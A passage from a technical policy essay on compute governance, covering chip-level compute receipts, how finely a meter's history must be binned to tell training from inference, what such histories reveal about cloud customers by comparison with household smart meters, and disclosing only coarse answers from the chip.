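Petrie and Aarne illustrate why the log needs a separate entry for each source. One chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single running sum, the second chip's sum would be 3,000. The first chip would then add its own 2,000 to that and get 5,000, counting its work twice. With separate entries, the first chip's log contains 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for the second, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Taking the higher of two counts for the same session is safe because a session's count only rises, so the higher count is more recent and includes the lower.

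During training, chips exchange gradients, which specify how the weights should change. Each chip sends its log along with its gradients, so every log soon lists all the other chips. When data leaves the cluster, the interlock can attach a signed certificate that contains the log. A checkpoint could carry this certificate from one block of training to the next.

In the three-block example, the first checkpoint would come with 10,000 entries of 3.3×10²⁰ FLOP each, or 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP in total. At the start of the second block, the chips begin new sessions and load the checkpoint, which brings the old entries into their logs. The total reaches 20,000 entries and 6.7×10²⁴ FLOP by the end of that block, and 30,000 entries and 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the third. If the fleet had started each block with new random weights, each log would have ended with 10,000 entries and 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. The two fleets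 would therefore have different receipts even though their bins were identical, however long the gaps between blocks.

The log needs about 28 bytes per source, so 30,000 entries take up 840 kB. Petrie and Aarne estimate 30 MB for a million sources, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically send one another.

A verifier wouldn't need to see the individual entries. Petrie and colleagues want the processors to combine them into a simple claim, such as that nobody has ever trained a model above a certain threshold on a given set of chips.

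### Data that arrives without a receipt

The scheme also has to account for data from outside, including training text, users' questions and any weights that arrive without a certificate. Otherwise the count could miss earlier compute behind a model. The interlock would record the size of such data and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later inspect the data and confirm that it was, for example, text written by people.

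Petrie and Aarne's alternative is a delay, with the interlock accepting outside data only if an auditor or a public blockchain could show that the data's hash had existed for some months. They estimate that if a system stopped any job at 10²⁶ FLOP and imposed a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in separate jobs would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. In our smaller example, a 90-day delay after each of the first two blocks would lengthen the run from 130 days to at least 209. Because a delay only slows a divided run, receipts without audits would still leave some runs uncounted.

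Honest developers would also have to wait three months before using new training data, or have it pass an audit. Users' questions need prompt answers, so Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without an explanation and keep a running total. A checkpoint of several terabytes would be far larger than what a user types into a chatbot.

### What receipts demand of the hardware

Receipts need everything a compute meter needs, because each interlock must have a count of the FLOP its own chip has done. The interlock must also monitor all the traffic. Petrie and Aarne favour building it into the network interface controller, the component that connects a chip to the rest of the cluster, because other companies might be able to modify that part without redesigning the chip. Some network switches add up gradients on the way between chips, and these would need interlocks too, or the logs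 would be lost there.

The interlocks must authenticate the traffic so that nobody can change a log as it passes between chips. As a rough estimate, encrypting and authenticating everything an H100 sends over its fast links to other GPUs would take computing equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity. Dedicated circuits could do this work instead.

A chip may also start sending a large result before it has finished calculating the rest, so the log at the start of the transmission would omit some of the work behind the later parts. Petrie and Aarne propose adding an allowance to the count in advance and halting the transmission if the chip exceeds it. The resulting error stays fixed because the receiving chips keep the highest count instead of adding successive counts together.

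One compromised interlock could do more damage than one falsified meter. To save effort, each interlock would share one encryption key with all the chips it sends data to, so an attacker who extracted the keys from one interlock could forge messages from the others that had shared keys with it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each interlock occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with its private key.

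All of this is still only a design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing a trustworthy guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that the whole research programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Nobody has yet shown that the logs stay correct in a cluster of thousands of chips when some fail mid-job, or that the scheme withstands an operator trying to defeat it. Receipts would also cover only chips with interlocks, so weights trained on older chips would count as outside data.

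### Where receipts and the law differ

A receipt includes all the computing that could have influenced a model, which isn't quite what the EU guidelines ask providers to count.

| Computing | Counts under the EU guidelines | Included in the bins | Included in the model's receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training of the same weights | Yes | Yes, but not linked to the model | Yes |
| Private synthetic data that the developer discarded | Yes | Yes | Only if the chip that generated it also sent something to the run |
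| Repeated calculations to save memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training a separate model that scores the answers | No | Yes | Yes, once its scores reach the run |
| Training a larger model whose outputs the new one learns from | No | Yes | Yes, once its outputs reach the run |

The operator could subtract some of the excess by proving what particular sessions did, since each has its own entry in the log. This works for a scoring model trained in a separate session, but not for repeated calculations, which happen in the same sessions as the training itself. If the chips repeated every forward pass, a receipt of 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP would count as only 9×10²⁴ under the guidelines, so the verifier couldn't tell which side of the threshold the model was on without knowing how the developer had trained it.

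## Does recording every second help to tell training from other work?

Hourly and daily bins don't show whether a busy period was training or inference. Finer bins might help, because the chips in a large training run repeat the same kind of step, and each step takes about a second. One-second bins are slightly too wide to record this pattern reliably, but quarter-second bins would capture it. Experiments in 2026 identified training from power and other signals with high accuracy, but no published experiment appears to have tried this with a count of operations alone.

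### Patterns from seconds to months

In each training step, the chips do most of their arithmetic in the forward and backward passes, and much less while they exchange gradients afterwards. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using published measurements from data centres. Its simulated training runs take 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second. The passes fill 55 to 80 per cent of each step, and power draw falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange. Fine-tuning steps are longer, at 1.4 to 3.3 seconds. Inference servers have a less regular pattern, because users' requests keep joining and leaving the batch.

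Even in training, the step time varies. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating GPU or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of per cent, for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1 to 2 per cent.

Checkpoints and hardware failures interrupt training on a scale of minutes to hours. Ordinary data-centre logs can record the longer interruptions. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a study of early signs of GPU failure, used production data with a median of ten minutes between readings. Such data can show that a job stopped for an hour, but not how long its training steps took.

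Inference load also varies with the time of day, because users send more requests in the afternoon than at four in the morning. A training run continues day and night for weeks or months.

### The half-period rule

A binned history shows a regular cycle correctly only if the bins are shorter than half the cycle's period. For a period P and a bin width w, the rule is

w < P/2

Each cycle then spans more than two bins, so the history can record both its busy and quiet parts. The table applies the rule to each pattern, assuming the developer saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes.

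| Pattern | Period | Bins must be shorter than |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fast training steps | 0.67 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
| Slow training steps | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Checkpoints | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Daily user demand | 24 hours | 12 hours |

The similar limit for separate blocks of training also applies to a whole run, even though a run is not a repeating cycle. A 90-day run therefore needs bins of at most 45 days.

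The rule gives only a minimum requirement. If saving a checkpoint stops the arithmetic for 20 seconds, the count in a ten-minute bin falls by 3.3 per cent, which ordinary variation could hide. Failures have no fixed period, so the bins need to be about as short as the stoppage to show it clearly.

Suppose one of our example chips takes exactly one second per training step. It computes for 0.7 seconds, then does no arithmetic for 0.3 seconds while it exchanges gradients. Its average speed is still 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Quarter-second bins that start with the step would hold 1.43×10¹⁴, 1.43×10¹⁴, 1.14×10¹⁴ and 0 FLOP, and the pattern would repeat every second. One-second bins would all hold 4×10¹⁴ FLOP, as if the chip had worked at a constant rate. Moving the bin edges would not change this, because every one-second bin would still cover one full cycle.

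If the step takes 1.25 seconds, one-second bins do vary, but misleadingly. Five bins cover exactly four steps, so the history shows a cycle of five seconds. The variation is also much smaller than the real one. Averaging over a bin of width w multiplies the size of a smooth cycle with frequency f by

|sin(πfw) / (πfw)|

For 0.8 steps a second and one-second bins, this factor is 0.23, so more than three quarters of the variation disappears.

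A gauge read once a second would show the same false five-second cycle, but at nearly its full size, because an instantaneous reading isn't averaged over the second. Experiments with gauges read once a second therefore don't show how well one-second bins would work.

### Recognising training from nine signals

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses measurements that NVIDIA GPUs already provide. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) use a current probe clamped around a GPU's power cables. The table compares the set-ups in these three papers with the simulation by Kimpson, Baker and Graham.

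| Study | Signals | Readings per second | Window | Hardware |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Processor use, memory use, memory occupied, power, temperature, two clock speeds, data traffic in and out | 1 | 5 to 120 seconds | Nine GPU models, up to 8 GPUs at a time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | About 10 million | 5 seconds | One H200 |
| Kimpson | Supply current | About 200,000 | 5 seconds | One H200 |
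| Kimpson and colleagues | Total power | 0.5 to 20 | 5 minutes | Simulated data centre |

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs totaling about 117 GPU-hours, including training, inference and other work such as rendering, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. For each window of time, they calculated 166 statistics, such as how much the power varied and whether its pattern repeated. They then used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether the GPU was training a model.

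With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. Five-second windows, with only five readings of each signal, gave almost the same accuracy. When the classifier was trained on eight GPU models and tested on a ninth, its accuracy was above 99 per cent, whichever model was left out. This whole approach is vulnerable to deliberate disguise, and accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads.

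Even when the work was not disguised, the classifier mistook 3.06 per cent of the non-training windows for training. At that rate, a chip that does only inference would cause about 88 false alarms a day, since a day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. A verifier would need to combine evidence from many windows before acting.

The classifier used several signals that an operation counter would not record, including memory use, temperature and data traffic. It used their absolute levels to separate AI from other work, and only their changes over time to separate training from inference.

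Rahman and Tajdari also showed that levels alone aren't enough to identify training. They tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and calculated how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of them (35 per cent), the ratio was within the range for training. Language models reading long prompts came especially close to training. A verifier who looked only for heavy arithmetic would therefore mistake some inference for training, even with a second counter for memory traffic.

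### What a current probe adds

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It used only the pattern of the current, not its overall size.

The weight update was the most recognisable part of training. The current drops during the update, probably because the chip has to wait for memory, and inference has no such step. The update needs little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves, so an operation counter with narrow enough bins should also record a dip.

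Kimpson instead trained the detector only on permitted work, using recordings of an idle GPU and of a small language model answering questions. The detector flagged anything that looked different from these. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training.

Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous monitor, moving the window forward one second at a time. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of training among ordinary inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time, so the result is weak evidence of how often a busy inference server would set off the alarm.

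Kimpson's results on "granularity" are about how finely an operator must describe its workloads, not about time resolution. A language model reads the prompt at a speed limited by the chip's computing speed, then writes its answer one token at a time at a speed limited by memory, so the two phases draw current differently. When the recordings of permitted work left out prompt reading, the detector flagged all prompt reading. When the recordings included it, the detector flagged one of 170 windows.

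An alarm therefore means that the work was undeclared but does not show whether it was training, since the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared non-AI work. The recordings also have to cover more than one day, because a detector based on a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference when that inference ran on other days. A company that serves many models would have to record far more kinds of work than Kimpson did with one model on one GPU.

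*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, trained its detector only on training runs of Llama language models, instead of on permitted work. The detector used windows of high-frequency power readings from a single GPU. It classed training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, as similar to the Llama runs. Inference and the training of an image-recognition network looked clearly different, and training BERT, an older type of language model, was borderline. Such a detector recognises a particular style of training, so it could miss a large run of another kind.

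In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues sent small computing tasks to T4 and H100 GPUs and timed the answers, without recording the GPUs' activity. The answers took longer when a language model was running on the same chip. In another test, an H100 had to keep 60 gigabytes of data in its own memory. The verifier checked at random intervals of up to two minutes, and the answer came more than 350 milliseconds late if the data was elsewhere. These delays show that something else is using the chip or its memory, but not whether it is training or inference. The study gives no error rates.

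### Accuracy with coarser readings

When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the number of readings from about 10 million a second to 38,000, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent. Always guessing the most common type of work would have been right 54.8 per cent of the time. But 38,000 readings a second is still far more than a compute meter is likely to keep in its history. The phases of a training step differed most at frequencies below 200 cycles a second, and recording that whole range would require bins shorter than 2.5 milliseconds under the half-period rule.

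Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested much less frequent readings, though only on simulated power traces. Their program cuts a five-minute trace into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each piece. It then looks for a strong cycle whose frequency changes only slowly from one piece to the next, which allows for the drift in a real run's step time. They set the alarm level so that 1 per cent of traces without a large training run would trigger it.

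| Reading method | Training runs detected |
|---|---:|
| 2 to 20 instantaneous readings a second | Nearly 100% |
| 1 instantaneous reading a second | 33% |
| 1 instantaneous reading every 2 seconds | No better than chance |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over half a second | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over one second | 32% |

A bin of width w averages the work over w and produces one value in that time. One-second bins therefore combine one-second averaging with one reading per second, each of which cut detection to about a third on its own. Half-second bins are at the limit of what worked, with about 90 per cent of runs detected, and quarter-second bins are well within that limit.

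At two readings a second, the program even detected runs whose steps were too fast to meet the half-period rule. A run with 1.3 steps a second appeared as a false cycle of 0.7 a second, which was still detectable. Bins that are slightly too wide can therefore reveal that the work is regular while giving the wrong step time.

Classifiers can mistake other repetitive work for training. In a separate simulation, Kimpson and colleagues tested five repetitive workloads that trained no model, including inference with requests arriving at regular intervals. Their classifiers labelled at least 97 per cent of the traces from each workload as training. Large batches of inference, such as those a company runs to test a new model on thousands of questions, could cause the same mistake.

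Measurements on a real cluster also show that one-second readings lose detail. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) recorded the activity of 319 GPUs at Princeton University every 100 milliseconds for ten days in 2024. Readings every one or ten seconds missed short bursts and pauses that appeared in the finer data. The multi-GPU jobs they examined had regular bursts of communication, as the simulations assume. The researchers were looking for wasted computing capacity, so they did not test whether the patterns could identify training.

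### What one count per bin could show

A count of operations may show the training rhythm more clearly than power does. A chip that is waiting for gradients still draws a lot of power but does little arithmetic, so its count could fall by much more than 30 per cent. The size of the drop depends on the software, because developers try to exchange some gradients while the chips are still computing others, and more overlap makes the drop smaller. Someone would have to measure the drop on real training runs, at several bin widths, before a verifier could rely on it.

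A compute meter measures the amount of computing directly but gives fewer clues to its type than power readings do. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* addresses the amount of computing rather than its type, and can derive only an upper limit on hidden computing from a power trace. A verifier could use the meter to find and measure a busy period, and a current probe to help identify the work.

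Five years of quarter-second bins at 8 bytes each would take up 5 GB per chip, four times as much as one-second bins. The chip doesn't need to keep all of them, because the classifiers in the table worked with windows of five minutes or less. Instead, the chip could keep hourly bins and save one five-minute stretch of quarter-second bins each day. At one byte per bin, those excerpts would add 2.2 MB over five years. As with Shavit's snapshots, the chip would have to choose the times at random. The excerpts could still miss a short run, or one that trained for only part of the day.

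The verifier would also have to examine each chip's fine history separately or correct the clocks often. With the clock drift in the earlier example, two chips' clocks could differ by a quarter of a second after three and a half hours, and adding their bins together would blur the rhythm.

Even hourly bins, which need only 24 numbers a day, provide one clue, because they show whether a fleet's workload rises and falls with its users' waking hours. If an operator says that its chips only answer questions from customers in one country, but the chips are just as busy at four in the morning as at four in the afternoon, the verifier has a reason to ask why. Overnight batches of inference could explain the pattern, so it is weaker evidence than a recognisable training step.

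## What does a finer history reveal about the chip's customers?

Narrower bins give more detail to anyone who obtains the record. A competitor could use the same daily rhythm that helps a verifier question an operator's account to infer when the operator's users are awake. Nobody appears to have varied the bin width of a compute counter and measured how much an outsider could learn about the chip's customers. Most of the inferences in this table therefore rest on reasoning, and the demonstrated ones come from experiments that used other signals.

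| Record | What an outsider could infer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime total | How heavily the chip has worked on average | Arithmetic |
| Monthly bins | Growth of the business, idle capacity | Reasoned |
| Daily bins | Start and end of large projects | Reasoned |
| Hourly bins | Users' waking hours, volume of use, outages | Reasoned |
| One-second bins | Timing of single batches, type of job | Job type demonstrated, but with nine signals instead of one count |
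| Quarter-second bins | Length of a training step | Demonstrated on simulated power readings |

### What each bin width gives away

One of our example chips would count 1.26×10²² FLOP in a year of uninterrupted training. If its total is only a quarter of that, it was often idle or did lighter work, but the total doesn't show which. A large customer could still use such totals to bargain with a cloud company over price. The totals are a poor guide to the company's sales, because customers pay for rented chips even when those chips are waiting for data.

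A dated history exposes individual projects. A rival could use daily bins to see when a developer's training run ended and guess when the new model would go on sale. The rival could also estimate how much data the developer used, which many developers keep secret. The 6ND formula implies that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that produced a model with 400 billion parameters used about 4.2 trillion tokens. If the chips repeated every forward pass, the estimate falls to 3.1 trillion. Hourly bins would barely improve the estimate, because they wouldn't help the rival tell whether the chips had repeated those passes.

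Hourly bins reveal more about a company that sells answers from a finished model. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 2×10¹¹ FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters. If the example fleet does only inference, at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, its counters record 3.6×10²¹ FLOP an hour, or 18 billion tokens. A competitor who knows the model's size could follow the company's traffic through the day and see how far it fell during an outage.

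One-second bins can reveal single requests on a lightly used chip. Suppose a law firm rents one chip to run a model with 30 billion parameters. Reading a document of 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, takes the model 1.2×10¹⁵ FLOP, or three seconds of work at the chip's training speed. The history would show when someone submitted the document and roughly how long it was, but not its contents. On a busy public service, many requests overlap and this detail disappears.

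Quarter-second bins could also reveal the compute in one training step. If the example fleet takes one second per step, each step uses 4×10¹⁸ FLOP, so the parameter count times the tokens per step is 6.7×10¹⁷. An outsider who guesses 4 million tokens per step would estimate that the model has 167 billion parameters, and a guess of 8 million would halve that estimate.

### What electricity meters reveal about households

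Household electricity meters also keep binned histories. They are the best measured comparison because researchers have tested what different interval lengths reveal.

Eibl and Engel (2015), in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, found that software gets worse at detecting the use of an individual appliance once the interval between meter readings exceeds half the time the appliance stays on. Such software usually starts by looking for sudden jumps in the load. If a 3-kilowatt kettle runs for four minutes, at least three one-minute readings show its full power. A 15-minute reading shows only an average increase of 0.8 kilowatts, which many other appliances could cause.

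The same limit applied to separate blocks of training, so hourly bins would show a customer's two-hour job clearly but might blur a 40-minute one.

*The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles* (Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiment, in which intervals started at 3 seconds. At 15 minutes, the data no longer revealed much about appliance use, apart from lighting. The software mostly failed by missing appliances, while the detections it made remained about as reliable as before. *Influence of data granularity on nonintrusive appliance load monitoring* (2014) likewise found that longer intervals hid many switching events but still allowed fairly reliable estimates of their size.

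Lasting characteristics of a household are harder to hide. Radovanovic and colleagues used a year of readings from Upper Austria, where 1,208 of 1,589 households had usable data. They summed the 15-minute readings into ten coarser versions, the coarsest with one number per week. For each version, they trained classifiers to predict eight characteristics, such as home size and whether there was a swimming pool, from a single week of data. The weeks came from different times of year, so the classifiers couldn't rely on one season.

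The predictions were scored on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For homes with more than two residents, the score was 0.57 with 15-minute data and 0.54 with hourly data. For large homes, apartments and homes with heat pumps, the score fell from about 0.65 with 15-minute data to about 0.36 with the coarsest data. Most of that drop came between two-hour and daily data. The score hardly changed between 15-minute and hourly data, or between daily and weekly data.

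Different household characteristics showed up in different features of the electricity data, which is also relevant to chips. At most interval lengths, the lowest load of the week was the best clue to a large home, since a bigger home tends to use more electricity even when there is little activity. A swimming pool was easier to recognise from changes within the day, such as a pump running at night. With 15-minute data, the classifier was right about pools 81 per cent of the time, but always guessing "no pool" would have been right for 73 per cent of households.

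A cloud company's typical load and fleet size are also lasting facts, so wide bins would do little to conceal them, though they protect short events better. Radovanovic and colleagues' two plateaus may not carry over, however. People's routines shape both household demand and the load on a chatbot, but a training run has some patterns that last about a second and others that last for months.

Even 15-minute electricity readings may show when nobody is home. Eibl, Burkhart and Engel, in *Unsupervised Holiday Detection from Low-resolution Smart Metering Data* (2018), looked for days when residents were away in the records of 869 households. One of their methods counts a day as a holiday if its peak daytime load is no more than 100 watts above the night's peak. The results looked plausible, but the researchers had no record of when the residents were away. An idle chip is easier to recognise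 than an empty home because its compute count stops rising.

### How regulators set the interval

Regulators have generally let households choose how much detail they share, but the default differs between countries and has changed over time.

| Households | Default reading | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, older meter and contract | Daily | Half-hourly or monthly instead |
| Britain, newer meter or contract | Half-hourly | Daily instead |
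| France | Daily | Allow the release of finer readings |
| Austria, under the act of December 2025 | Every 15 minutes | Opt out, with exceptions |

The British rules come from Ofgem's *Decision on the statutory consultation on proposals to modify electricity supply licence* (2022). The supplier E.ON Next puts the divide between older and newer customers at November 2022. Half-hourly readings let the market charge suppliers for what their customers actually used at each time of day. Ofgem estimated that this would bring consumers a net benefit of £1.6 billion to £4.5 billion by 2045. One respondent warned that too many people might opt out, and another wanted half-hourly readings to be the default for older customers too. Ofgem kept its planned rules. Very small businesses with newer meters or contracts can't opt out.

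French electricity meters can store finer data than they send. The grid company collects daily totals without asking the customer, but not hourly or half-hourly ones, according to records of the Assemblée nationale. The meter stores hourly values unless the customer objects, and sends them only with the customer's express consent, according to another parliamentary record. In 2012 the privacy regulator, CNIL, proposed that meters make it technically impossible for the grid company to collect readings less than 10 minutes apart, according to a parliamentary question.

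Consent also has to be specific. CNIL (2020) criticised the energy company EDF for asking customers to share "daily" consumption "every 30 minutes", as if the two were equivalent, when half-hourly data reveal more about people's habits. A cloud contract that mentions only "usage data" would similarly leave customers unsure how detailed the data are.

Austria has moved from opt-in to opt-out. Freshfields' *Austria’s New Electricity Act Navigating the grid of tomorrow* explains that the new act makes quarter-hourly values standard and limits the right to refuse where the grid company needs the data to manage the network. According to notes published by the Austrian Parliament, the opt-out also applies in principle to daily values.

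In a non-binding opinion, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice found that Austrian rules treating daily readings as normal do not conflict with data protection law, as long as customers know in advance why a company may retrieve data outside the normal interval (summarised in MLex, 2025). A compute treaty could likewise set a routine bin width and list the reasons for which a verifier may ask for a finer one.

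### Where the comparison with households fails

Most of a cloud chip's customers are firms. They worry more about exposing trade secrets than personal routines such as sleep, and data protection law may not help them because it protects individuals. Some firms can negotiate privacy terms with a cloud company, but a small firm may have to accept the standard contract.

Customers also change much more often than households do. One chip might serve a drug company in March and a game studio in April, and a five-year history would cover both. The bins don't identify either firm, so to connect a busy week with a customer, an outsider also needs the rental dates from the operator's billing records. A verifier that receives both the history and the billing records can reconstruct each customer's use in detail.

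Removing customers' names from the histories protects large customers least. All the chips in a training run start and stop together, so an outsider could group them by comparing their histories and count how many each unnamed customer rented. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that only a handful of companies train models at the frontier, so if 100,000 chips all become busy on the same morning, few companies are likely to have rented them.

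When several customers share one chip, the meter records only their combined work, which partly hides each of them. One respondent told Ofgem about University College London research that put the minimum group size for anonymity at nine households. Ofgem declined to prescribe a number because the right amount of grouping depends on how a company uses the data. Even nine customers on a chip might not be enough if one of them does nearly all the computing.

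If only two customers share a chip, each can work out the other's usage, provided it can read the chip's total. If the chip records 1.4×10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour and one customer knows that its own programs used 9×10¹⁷, the other must have used 5×10¹⁷. Either customer could repeat the subtraction for every hour in the history.

Researchers also have much better data on households. Radovanovic and colleagues used residents' questionnaire answers to train and check their classifiers. A rival who wanted to recognise types of business from hourly compute counts would first have to collect many histories from known customers. A large cloud operator could do that easily, but a thief with a single stolen file could not.

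### How much more do faster signals reveal?

Some physical signals from a GPU reveal far more than its workload type. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues used an antenna several metres from a GPU to recover the complete architecture of neural networks from its electromagnetic emissions. The architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers, which companies often keep secret. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports an accuracy of up to 97.6 per cent for the layer structure and says such attacks can work through a wall.

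Gargiulo and Kulp cite other attacks that recovered a network's weights from physical signals. Some reconstructed users' text by working out which parts of a model were active. This is possible because many large models contain specialised sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, so which experts are active depends on the text.

These attacks rely on detail that an hourly count doesn't contain. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded at 10 million readings a second and found most of the signal from AI work at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second. Under the half-period rule, recording that whole range would require bins shorter than 25 microseconds. An hourly bin adds up 144 million intervals of that length, and a one-second bin adds up 40,000. NVIDIA's own monitoring updates only tens of times a second.

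If a model with 80 layers takes 20 milliseconds to produce each token, each layer takes about a quarter of a millisecond. A quarter-second bin then combines about 1,000 layer computations, and an hourly bin about 14.4 million. The total doesn't show the order of the layers or their individual sizes, but it can still help an outsider estimate the size of the whole model, as in the training-step example.

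The risk of exposing a model's architecture therefore comes mainly from the instruments that a verifier might use alongside a meter. A current probe could help the verifier distinguish training from inference, but the probe's raw recordings would be much more sensitive than the meter's bins. An attacker who can place an antenna near the server can learn about the architecture without the meter.

### Who is exposed to whom in a cloud

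The operator already assigns the chips, bills the customers and can monitor how busy each GPU is, so an hourly compute history adds little to what it can see. The main change is that the operator can't erase the record. A cloud company that now deletes old monitoring data, perhaps because a customer asked it to, would still have years of history on its chips. This matters most to AI developers who rent from a company that also builds competing models.

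The verifier gains much more, because it normally has no view into the data centre. It learns how much idle capacity the operator has, when the operator's services fail and how quickly the operator's business is growing. It also learns about customers who never agreed to deal with it. A hospital that rents 50 chips to analyse scans has no part in a treaty on frontier models, but its work appears in the bins recorded for the same fleet.

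A thief could obtain the records from the operator or the verifier, or perhaps from a chip after its sale. Once the thief had access, the records would be easy to copy, since five years of hourly bins from 10,000 chips take up only 3.5 GB. A theft from one cloud company exposes that company and its customers, while an international verifier's records could expose every operator in the scheme, although they may not include customers' names.

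### Objections to metering and the replies

O'Gara and colleagues expect companies to worry that any new data leaving their chips will give attackers another way to steal trade secrets. They propose limiting what leaves the chip, assuring users that those limits hold and requiring good security from whoever receives the data. A compute meter is well suited to limiting what leaves the chip because it never handles weights, prompts or training data. But the bins can still reveal launch dates and traffic, so promising that the record contains "only numbers" would not satisfy most developers.

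Developers of the largest models already report training compute to governments under existing rules, so a metered total for a declared run would mostly confirm a number the regulator has. A complete daily history would also give the dates of all the chips' other work, which the regulator doesn't have. The trade-secret objection is therefore much stronger against a daily history than against two readings taken just before and after a declared run.

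State surveillance is a separate concern. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a government with too much information about chips, and too much power to restrict them, could hinder legitimate business, slow innovation or infringe on personal freedom. They argue that governance should therefore focus on the few frontier developers and leave start-ups and academic researchers alone. High-end data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so even a rule covering all of them would not affect people's phones or laptops.

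That reply is less reassuring for cloud customers, because start-ups and universities rent the same models of chip as frontier developers. A manufacturer can't know who will use a chip over the next five years, so it would have to put the meter in every chip. The limit would have to apply to reading the meters, for example by excluding customers who never rent more than a certain number of chips. But a developer could then split a large run among several small accounts, so the verifier would need a way to check who controls them.

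Leaks might also intensify competition between AI developers. If a company learned from stolen bins that a rival had started training on 100,000 chips, it might bring forward its own run or shorten its safety tests. O'Gara and colleagues instead emphasise that companies may feel pressure to race if they suspect their rivals of breaking the rules, and that trustworthy evidence of compliance would reduce this pressure. Both effects are plausible, but they depend on different information, because a company can be reassured that its rival stayed below a threshold without learning when the rival's chips were busy.

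Consent could answer some of these objections. O'Gara and colleagues want to create tools that governments and developers can choose whether to use, and they expect some owners to welcome a cheap way to prove that they follow the rules. An owner who wants to sell chips abroad or reassure a regulator might share a history voluntarily. In a cloud, however, the operator owns the chips, and its consent doesn't cover the hospital or the law firm whose work the history records. A voluntary scheme also wouldn't reach an operator with something to hide. If the law makes metering compulsory for that reason, customers can still ask for advance notice of the bin width, the retention period and who may read the record.

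## Can a chip keep a fine history and disclose only a coarse one?

A chip can store its history at one resolution and disclose it at a coarser one. It could keep five years of hourly bins and release only monthly totals, or only a "yes" or "no" to one agreed question. The hourly record would still exist if a dispute arose. O'Gara and colleagues want to limit what information leaves the chip and to share it with as few people as possible, ideally only with the owner's knowledge and consent.

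Customers also need a reason to believe that the detail stays on the chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages. Concerns about privacy and security weaknesses kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the design of a governance mechanism, though not the rest of the chip, so that developers can see exactly what it releases.

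### Answers calculated on the chip

Suppose the agreed question is how much computing the chip did in its busiest 30 days. Every hour, the chip adds the newest bin to a running 30-day sum and subtracts the bin that is now too old. If the result is the highest so far, the chip stores it. When asked, the chip signs and reports only that number, without a date. A chip from the example fleet that trained at its full sustained rate for one month of the year would report 1.04×10²¹ FLOP, and the verifier wouldn't learn which month it was.

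Summing these answers across a fleet can overstate how much it did in its busiest 30 days. If half of the 10,000 chips train only in March and the other half only in June, every chip reports 1.04×10²¹ FLOP. The sum is 1.04×10²⁵, above the EU threshold, although the fleet never did more than 5.2×10²⁴ in any 30 days. The sum is an upper bound, but an exact figure requires adding the chips' bins hour by hour before looking for the busiest period. The guarantee processors of Petrie and colleagues could do this among themselves and report only whether the total was below some limit.

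The chip could also enforce the limit itself, which would reduce the need to share data, as O'Gara and colleagues note. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", rules that an owner accepts for a fixed period and can't lift early. If the earlier cap of 10²¹ FLOP per chip applied to any 30-day period instead of a lifetime, the fleet could not reach 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, and the verifier would need to know only that the rule was in force. Petrie and colleagues warn that enforcement is harder to build than verification, and that it gives whoever sets the rules an easy way to control the chips.

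A verifier who never sees the bins must trust the program that calculates the answer as well as the counter. The arithmetic takes almost no computation. Nobody has built such a system for an accelerator, and Petrie and colleagues call their mechanisms rough sketches.

### How repeated questions rebuild the bins

A chip that answers many coarse questions can give away its fine history. Let S(k) be the total for the 720 hourly bins that start with bin k. Moving the window forward by one hour gives

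S(k+1) − S(k) = B(k+720) − B(k)

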